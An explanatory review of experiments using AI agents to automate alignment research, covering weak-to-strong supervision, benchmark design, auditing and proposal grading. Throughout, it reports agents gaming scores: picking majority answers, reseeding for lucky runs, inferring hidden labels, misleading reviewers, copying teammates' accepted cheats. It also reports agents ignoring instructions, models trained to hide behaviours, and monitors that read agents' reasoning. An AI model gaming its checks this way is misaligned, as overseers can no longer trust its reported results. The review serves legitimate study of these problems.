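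They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments, and it could request AI reviews of its drafts.

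The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first scored 2 and the second scored 1. Both reviewers found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing very hard to follow. In the second project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

Some of the work impressed the reviewers. The agents surveyed the literature well and did all of the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. Someone judging these projects as proposals might well have approved them.

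Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out what went wrong, and they describe five failures:

- The agents had poor judgement about what publishable research requires. They relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
- They did not respond creatively to problems with their research design. When an AI review criticised it, they usually added caveats or made narrower claims.
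- They did not go back and start again. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.
- They managed their resources badly, finishing with more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They gradually stopped following instructions, including rules on how long to spend exploring ideas. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

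The AI reviews of the drafts were only partly useful. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. But it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the authors rejected outright, and it listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Both papers were poor, so the study cannot show whether the stricter reviewer can recognise a good paper or rejects everything.

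Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The reviewers, both co-authors of the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already chosen a different way to answer the question. The core team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledges that the team also has a position in the debate, since some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To counter this, they recruited collaborators with opposing views and published the reviews and logs, except for material that would reveal an unpublished paper. They also repeated the second project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. Newer models have since replaced both tested models, so current agents may do better.

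The verdicts are probably sound, because reviewers seem to agree more about bad papers than good ones. In the data that Hatzel and colleagues used, the correlation between reviewers' scores was 0.41 for rejected papers and 0.21 for accepted ones, although the first figure comes from only 26 papers. A reviewer's attachment to a particular method would matter more if the agent had written a good paper that took a different approach. One could check for this by giving human researchers the same question and six days, and not telling the reviewers who wrote which paper. One could also hide the original findings and ask agents to predict them, which would depend less on the reviewers' opinions.

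Kirgis and colleagues present shadow evaluations as a complement to automatic scoring and blind review. These evaluations require unpublished papers and days of expert time, so a developer could not run enough of them to train agents. They are better suited to occasional audits of agents trained in some other way. They also require a question that people have already worked on for months. A good result would be a reason to trust the agent's research in general, but it would not show whether the agent was right about a question that nobody else had studied.

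## Scoring progress on a measurable alignment problem

A developer can rely less on reviewers by giving agents a problem that a program can score. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported doing this with the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 came close to a perfect score, but it is less clear how much they helped solve the underlying alignment problem.

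### Weak-to-strong supervision

If people train a model more capable than they are, they will sometimes reward wrong answers, and the model may learn to repeat their mistakes. To study this, researchers use a weak model to stand in for the people and a strong model to stand in for the more capable AI. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some errors, and the strong model learns from those labels.

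*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which introduced this set-up, argues that the strong model should already understand the task, so the weak labels only need to bring that knowledge out. A successful training method would produce a model that disagrees with its teacher when the teacher is wrong.

The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR). The research group EleutherAI writes it as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

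Here *weak* is the weak model's performance, *student* is the strong model's performance after training on the weak model's labels, and *ceiling* is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels.

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it had learned from correct labels. The gap is then 20 percentage points. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% recovers 4.6 of those points, for a PGR of 0.23, while one that brings it to 79.4% recovers 19.4, for a PGR of 0.97. If the strong model copies the weak model's answers, mistakes included, the PGR is 0, and if it does worse than the weak model, the PGR is negative.

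PGR is only informative if the performance gap is large. In this example, one percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were 62%, one point would change it by 0.5, and ordinary noise could be mistaken for a breakthrough. Wen and colleagues chose two small open models with a substantial performance gap, one with about half a billion parameters and one with about 4 billion.

Researchers also need correct labels to calculate PGR, both to find the ceiling and to test the student. They have correct labels for tasks that people can already check, but they wouldn't have them for tasks beyond human ability, which are the reason for studying the problem. Someone still has to judge whether a method that works on tasks people can check would also work on tasks beyond human ability.

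### Nine agents and two researchers

In the agents' main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Wen and colleagues also built two other tasks, which involved judging whether mathematics solutions and computer code, respectively, were correct. They had the agents develop methods on the chat task because it was the hardest to cheat on.

To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23.

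Each agent then worked in its own sandbox, where it could run experiments and read the other agents' findings and code. The sandbox contained no correct labels. An agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which returned a PGR, with no limit on submissions. After five days and 800 agent-hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. They also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result shows that a fairly cheap automated search can beat a modest human effort, but not that an agent does better research than a person in the same time.

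Some of the agents' methods made sensible use of what the strong model already knew. One, with a PGR of 0.75, discarded half the training examples and mostly kept those whose labels fitted the way the strong model grouped the data. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the strong model for giving the same verdict when the two chatbot answers swapped places. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had already suggested that researchers could measure consistency without correct labels.

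Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and say that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They had worried that the agents would pile up tricks that only suited one dataset. The methods became more complicated at first, but their complexity then levelled off while PGR kept rising.

### Giving agents different starting points

The nine agents that reached 0.97 each began with a different short, vague suggestion from the researchers. One suggestion, which Clark quotes in his AI newsletter *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model knows without using labels.

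Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without suggestions. This team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic's announcement says it still reached almost three times the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.7.

The second team seems to have done worse because its agents all tried similar things. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They used Shannon entropy to measure how widely the agents were spread across the families. This is 0 bits if all nine agents are working in the same family and about 3.2 bits if each is working in a different one. Agents without suggestions quickly settled on a few families, while agents with suggestions stayed spread out.

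In earlier trials, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, which required them to follow a fixed sequence of steps or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The fixed sequence made them run full experiments before doing a quick check of whether an idea made sense. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these trials at full scale.

It is unclear whether different starting points help in general, because Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind. Chen and colleagues later ran seven teams of each kind on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Teams whose five agents each started from a different human researcher's idea explored more widely at first than teams whose agents all shared one idea, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and neither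 kind of team finished ahead of teams that had no human idea.

This could be because Chen and colleagues gave their agents complete research proposals while Wen and colleagues gave theirs only hints, or because the two studies used different problems. It is reasonable for a developer to try varied hints, since they take almost no effort, but not to count on them to raise the final score.

Clark says that people's only meaningful role in the April experiment was choosing research directions. But people also chose the problem, built the datasets, decided what to score and caught the agents cheating.

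### Whether the gains carried over

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' best methods from the chat task on the mathematics and coding tasks. They could adjust each method's settings but not add or remove parts. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics, but on coding it was worse than copying the weak teacher.

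The second method failed on coding because it relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. A developer who saw only the chat score would not have known about this dependence.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data about which chatbot answers people found helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

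Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the tested method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. If the technical report is right, this test did not cover the method with a PGR of 0.97.

The method estimates where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects those labels using the strong model's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the fault lay in how they measured the preferences, because they used only one simple method, asking the model to answer A or B immediately. A single attempt with one method is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't work on larger models. But there is no evidence yet that they do, and those are the models for which a developer would mainly want the research.

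### How the agents took shortcuts

Some of the agents' high scores did not come from learning from a weak teacher. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding task, agents grouped solutions by the AI model that had produced them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Some ran the code to see whether it worked.

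Agents exploited the scoring in other ways. They trained the same method many times from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. In an extreme case, an agent used the lucky model to train the next one, then repeated the process. Agents also used the scoring service to work out some of the hidden labels.

Luck can make a large difference to PGR. If accuracy varied randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 100 runs would be about 2.5 points above the average. With the 20-point gap from the earlier example, that adds 0.125 to the PGR without any improvement in the method.

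Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and took the same shortcuts.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, so the known shortcuts should not explain the 0.97, but unnoticed shortcuts could still have contributed. The agents also received scores on the same test data throughout, and the 0.97 is the highest of many attempts. The 0.94 on mathematics is stronger evidence that the best method works, because the agents had developed it on a different task.

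### Why unfamiliar test data did not expose them

Wen and colleagues had tried to guard against this problem by making part of each task's test data out-of-distribution, meaning that it differed from the training data. The mathematics test included problems from a different competition, and the coding test included harder problems. A method that relies on quirks of the training data should do worse on data without those quirks. Yet on both tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the out-of-distribution test.

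One likely reason is that the unfamiliar data had the same weaknesses. The most common answer can be right in both competitions, and an agent can run a program whether the problem is easy or hard. The agents also received scores that included this data, so they could choose methods that happened to do well on it.

A more basic reason is that an out-of-distribution test checks whether a method still works on new data, and some of these shortcuts did. Picking the most common answer is often a good way to solve a mathematics problem, and it is a shortcut here only because the aim was to learn from a weak teacher. If most of the available answers contained an error that people could not recognise, the method would choose the error. Finding this kind of shortcut requires examining how a method gets its score, as well as whether the score holds up on new data.

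Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents work on several datasets at once and then testing the agents' ideas on new ones. Chen and colleagues went on to do this in August.

### Designing evaluations as the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, instead of proposing and testing ideas. Researchers need to find metrics on which agents can raise their scores without overfitting, that is, without settling on methods that work only on the data used for scoring.

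Their own difficulties support this conclusion, at least for problems that a program can score. They worked hard to prevent cheating. In the coding task, for instance, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions at each difficulty level so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty. Agents still found ways to cheat on two of the three tasks. People then had to decide which methods counted as cheating, because PGR was high either way.

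Bowkis and colleagues also expect that, early in automation, people will judge whether agents are improving alignment or only the metric. They think agents may later invent their own metrics, and give PGR as an example of the kind they might invent. People would then have to check the choice of metric as well as the results, and a badly chosen metric is harder to spot than a low score.

Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because solving it could make fuzzy research easier to evaluate. If agents found a method that worked across many kinds of task, developers could use people's imperfect judgements to train agents to do the evaluation. The failure on coding and the production result suggest that the current methods are not general enough for this.

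### The dispute over numbers-go-up research

Alignment researchers were already arguing about whether to organise their work around scores. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that having so few scores harms the field. People who design model architectures or make AI systems run faster know which number they are trying to improve, but alignment researchers often can't say what would count as progress. So newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and researchers defer to a few leading figures who disagree with one another.

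Marks proposes a score for alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or bad behaviour. Researchers train a model to have a flaw, and an AI agent that has not been told about the flaw tries to find it. A new auditing tool counts as progress if the agent finds the flaw more often when it has the tool. For example, someone who invents a way to compare two models would give it to the agent and measure whether it helped, whereas at present they might run it themselves and see whether the results look plausible.

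Marks says only that this score has "the right shape" to measure progress. In 2025 only one high-quality test model existed for open-ended audits, and Marks estimates that building it took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* also warns, in an appendix, against relying only on planted flaws, because researchers might develop techniques that find those but miss flaws that arise naturally.

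In a comment below the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach. Ngo argues that great science comes from new ways of understanding a subject, which researchers can't score against the old ones. If physicists after Galileo had focused on improving metrics, they would not have known which ones to improve and would have missed most of what came later. Ngo thinks machine learning researchers already focus too much on scores and too little on explaining how AI systems think, and that this is much of the reason alignment is a problem. Ngo says junior researchers should learn to understand misalignment for themselves, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads them.

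Marks replied that one of the best ways to show an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945. Ngo answered that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Few people who didn't already have the theory of evolution could have listed the puzzles in biology it would explain.

Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but pointed out that the post recommends one particular metric, not inventing metrics in general. Marks added that Ngo's argument applies to any problem set in advance, whether or not it has a metric. These points narrow the disagreement considerably. Ngo has a strong case against letting scores decide what the whole field works on, but says little about whether this particular score would mislead auditors.

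Another commenter argued that scientists can usually do without such scores because they can check one another's predictions against reality. Checking predictions is much harder in alignment, so researchers without a good measure may depend on reputation instead.

The dispute was about human researchers, and both sides' arguments are weaker for AI agents. Marks is not very worried about gaming, because people who work on model training rarely look for tricky ways to improve their scores. Wen and colleagues' agents repeatedly looked for such tricks. Ngo's alternative is to trust good researchers to judge their own work, but the agents in the shadow evaluations judged theirs badly.

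Other commenters focused on the test models. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, worried that they would differ too much from the dangerous cases. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so simply questioning them works well, but it may not work on a more capable system. Fabien Roger argued that most of the difficulty and most of the value lie in building good test models. Roger expects a technique to work almost always on some models and almost never on others, so raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% matters much less than finding a technique that solves a case nothing else can. Marks agreed that the test models matter but gave more weight to small improvements.

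Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), including Marks, have since built a much larger set of test models in *AuditBench*, with 56 versions of an open model that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers taught half of the models their behaviour through documents describing it and the other half through example conversations. They then trained all the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding.

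The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. Such a score is useful because it can show that a promising tool does not help. One tool, which changed the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Other tools produced good evidence when researchers tested them separately but did not help the investigator, which sometimes failed to use them or could not separate the useful evidence from the noise.

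The results also support the critics. The best tool had the model continue pieces of text, using prompts that a second AI model had written, and it raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. On models that had learned from documents, the rate was above 80% for both methods of training against confession, which implies a rate of about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. Researchers could therefore keep raising the overall figure by getting better at auditing the first kind of model while making little progress on the second. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble more, and a higher score on AuditBench cannot settle that question because the flaws in its models are all planted.

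## Making a benchmark score harder to game

The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had a single score to raise and found several shortcuts. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tried to build a score that agents could raise only by doing what the researchers wanted. Public benchmarks already measured all ten failures the team studied, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of telling the truth).

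Each team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that fixed one failure in a small open model. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score, posted the result to the team's shared forum, and tried again. Nine of the ten teams tried more than 150 methods.

### Several benchmarks and a geometric mean

The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure and required each one to differ from the others in its subject, scoring, format or source of data. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, hid harmful requests behind a string of adversarial text, a role-play or a rewording, so a model that learned to spot only one disguise would still fail on the others. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers to check that the labels were correct and that bad answers showed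 the failure itself and not a misunderstanding of the task.

The score on one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, which Chen and colleagues call the headroom closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here *baseline* is the model's score before the agents train it, and 1 is a perfect score. A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. The measure resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score rather than another model's performance.

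The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* fractions. Suppose a method closes 0.5 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third. The ordinary mean is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.33, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0, which is 0. An agent therefore has to improve on every benchmark, whereas an ordinary mean would let it ignore the hardest one and still do well.

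The drawback is that small changes on the hardest benchmark have a large effect on the overall score. If the third fraction goes from 0 to 0.01, the geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.14. On a 200-question benchmark with a baseline of 50%, that takes one more correct answer. A method can also make substantial progress and still score low. The best method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only about 26%, which implies that it closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

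The plain geometric mean also works badly with many goals. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten failures at once, they took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved, then multiplied it by the share of failures that improved. Closing half of two gaps and none of a third then scores 0.33 again. Because agents no longer have to improve every failure to score well, the researchers also rejected any method that made one failure significantly worse.

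One experiment tested whether several benchmarks were necessary by giving a team only one, for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse.

They then repeated the test with three larger teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. All three teams raised their own score, but on average their winning methods made almost no difference on the tests they had not seen. This is good evidence that a gain on one benchmark is a poor measure of progress on the underlying failure. It does not show how many benchmarks are enough.

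### A hidden benchmark

Agents can still find a method that works on all the benchmarks they know about and nothing else. The held-out, or hidden, benchmark for each failure guards against this. Its data was stored under a separate user account that the agents' account could not read, and the agents never received a score on it.

A hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the others, because a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies when instructed to. It also had to use different scenarios or a different subject, so that a method could not pass by fitting the familiar data.

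| Failure | Gap closed on the agents' benchmarks | What was new in the hidden benchmark | Size of the larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent using tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen type of jailbreak | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes, new occupations | 2× |
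| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, same benchmark | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games, same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback from the user | 2× |

The top-scoring method for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers also applied one of the leading methods for each failure to a larger model, and the gains persisted.

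Moving from text to an agent that uses tools was a harder test than the hidden tests for power seeking and privacy, which came from benchmarks that the agents were already working on. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about how the methods would work on the most capable models.

### The capability check and what it let through

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the evaluator also tested each trained model on 300 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 200 grade-school math problems and 200 prompts containing explicit instructions. It rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of the three scores lay entirely below the untrained model's, however safe the trained model had become.

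This rule catches only large losses. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so the two intervals can still overlap after a 10-point drop. Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that the check passes drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten runs, falling by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The winning method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on mathematics.

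Anthropic's announcement of the study says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The check can only rule out a collapse in capabilities, so it cannot support that claim. Any one of the drops in instruction-following could be due to chance, but ten drops out of ten would be very unlikely if training had no effect.

Several drops in usefulness were just under the limit, and this may not be a coincidence. Agents learned after each attempt whether the method had passed the check. If safety and usefulness conflict, the highest-scoring method that passes will tend to give up nearly as much usefulness as the check allows.

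Something similar happened when twelve agents spent a week on all ten failures in a model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers also checked whether the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best method that passed scored 21.6 and was at the refusal limit. Another method scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten failures, but it was rejected because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods that the checks rejected, 69 had this problem. Without the refusal check, the agents could have more than doubled their score, mostly by making the model less helpful.

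A developer could make the capability check stricter by using more questions. With the same rule, catching a 3-point drop would take about 3,200 questions instead of 200, or 16 times as many. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would need fewer questions, because it removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. The developer could also reverse the burden of proof and accept a method only with good evidence that it lowers the score by less than, say, 3 points.

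### Frozen descriptions and code monitors

Each agent described its method in advance in a short paper, which also covered the reasons for trying the method, the related work and the data. The system locked this text and later published it unchanged alongside the result, so agents could not invent a rationale after seeing which method had worked. The papers also gave people a readable record of far more methods than they could have re-run.

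A description is useful only if it matches what the agent did. One AI monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out an important detail. Another monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. Approval applied only to that version of the code, so an agent could not get a harmless program approved and then change it.

After each run, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. Of these, 26 involved resubmitting an unchanged model, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its failure, and none became a winning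 method.

The 2.4% rate counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models. Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the code and confirmed the flagged cases, so it may have missed tricks it would not recognise as cheating.

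### An audit that nothing was selected on

The researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to help choose which methods to study further, so those benchmarks were no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. For that they used Petri, which simulates adversarial conversations. An AI auditor invented new scenarios lasting one, three or five turns, and a judge scored the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

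This is probably the most convincing result in the study, because neither the agents nor the researchers had chosen a method based on its Petri score. The result still depends on AI judgement, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. If that model fails to recognise some kinds of bad behaviour, the audit will miss them, however carefully the researchers keep the audit separate.

Chen and colleagues gave up this protection in a later test on a much more capable model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, which produced the released version of Claude Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

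The agent in this experiment was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% is the best of many attempts on a known test. No separate audit shows whether the improvement extends beyond Petri. Anthropic's production procedure also has to achieve much more than good results on these ten failures, so the announcement compares a narrow job with a much broader one when it calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient. The experiment does show that a weaker model can quickly improve a stronger one on a measure that people have already chosen.

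### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had published on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

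The contest was unfair because the researchers never saw a score. They submitted a written proposal, which the team implemented and tested. The agents could try something, see which benchmark was lowering their score and adjust. Such feedback matters especially with a geometric mean and a capability check, because either can give a promising idea a zero over one fixable problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero.

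The choice of which results to compare also makes a large difference. For deception, Anthropic's announcement says that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. The announcement also says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

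For jailbreaks, even the best human idea closed only 10% of the headroom, while the agents' best closed 67%. A fairer test would let researchers revise their methods after seeing scores, or compare the researchers' proposals with the agents' first attempts. Chen and colleagues conclude more modestly that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

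### Picking the best of 150 noisy scores

Even with all of the safeguards in place, and even if nobody reruns a method to get a luckier result, the best of 150 noisy scores is probably too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a method truly closes half of the gap between the baseline and 100% accuracy on four benchmarks, each with 200 questions and a baseline of 50%. The method's true accuracy is then 75%, and its measured accuracy on each benchmark has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or about 6% of the 50-point gap. Averaging the four results halves the error, so the overall score has a standard error of about 3% of the gap.

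If 150 methods each closed exactly 50% of the gap, and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 2.65 standard errors above the truth. The top-scoring method would appear to close 50 + 2.65 × 3 = 58% of the gap, although it was no better than the rest.

Real methods differ in quality, which makes the problem smaller. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as

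σ × √(1 − λ) × m

where σ is the standard error of a score, λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, and *m* is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve (2.65 for 150). Suppose the methods' true quality has a standard deviation of 4 points around an average of 50%. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and λ is 16/25, or 0.64. The winner scores about 63% on average, but its true value is about 58.5%. The search has found a better method, but over a third of its apparent lead over the average method is luck.

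This example probably overstates the effect, because it treats the errors as independent. If every method faces the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all their scores without favouring any one. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the bias in a program that searches for good machine-learning models and found it was only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a simple formula predicted. The agents' methods may also have shared much of their error, since 98% of those for sycophancy used the same basic technique. But methods do not share the error that comes from randomness in training.

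Small benchmarks can make the problem much worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Benchmarks in the August study had about 200 questions on average, so their scores could plausibly be inflated by a few points.

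A few points would not explain the agents' lead over researchers on jailbreaks, but they could easily change which of two similar methods ranks first. This also happens on public leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that luck added 0.9 points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points.

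The Petri results also suggest that the very highest benchmark scores meant little. For deception, a mid-ranked method had an audit score of 5.4 and the winner 5.7, where lower is safer. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they could not tell whether progress had stopped or just slowed.

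The remedy is to test the winner again on questions that weren't used to choose it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) recommends settling on a shortlist first and then scoring it on separate questions. The new test also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but any single estimate of the improvement was still off by about 6 points.

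### Cheating that spreads through shared results

The five agents on each team could read one another's results and code, ranked by score. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one sycophancy run, the proportion of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Sharing plausibly helps, but this is weak evidence for it because repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than that. Sharing also lets agents see how another agent cheated successfully.

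*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how much this matters in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions told them not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

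Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also told 68 single agents, without showing them an example of cheating, that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated.

Agents often cheated even after an earlier cheat had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat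 with no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Chen and colleagues started a new session for every attempt, which may have limited carry-over, but their agents could still read the forum.

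Vaid's set-up probably exaggerates the risk for alignment research, because agents could pass the faulty test only by cheating, whereas the agents in the August study could raise their scores honestly. Most of Vaid's experiments also used a single OpenAI model and began with a planted cheat.

Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But in a different coding set-up, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. A developer should therefore test the particular model it plans to use, with that model working in a team.

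Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For a team like the ones in the August study, this would mean checking each result for cheating before it appears on the forum. Chen and colleagues checked the code at that stage, but they searched the agents' full records only after the run had ended. By then, the rest of the team had had time to learn from any cheat that got through. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop it from spreading.

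## Grading research proposals and agendas against expert judgement

Benchmarks and held-out tests grade completed research, but a developer also has to decide which research to do next. Agents can write proposals much faster than anyone can carry them out, and a badly chosen project can waste months of work and a lot of computing power. On fuzzy questions, even the finished project may not show whether it was worth doing, so the developer relies more on judging the proposal.

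Plans can be judged by asking experts, or by using an AI model to predict what experts would say. Both methods depend on experts being able to recognise a good plan, and evidence from grant funding suggests that their ability to do so is limited.

### Proposals and agendas

A proposal describes one project's question, why it matters and how to answer it. An agenda is a set of related projects. An agenda can be poor even if every proposal in it is good, because the projects may all rely on the same assumption.

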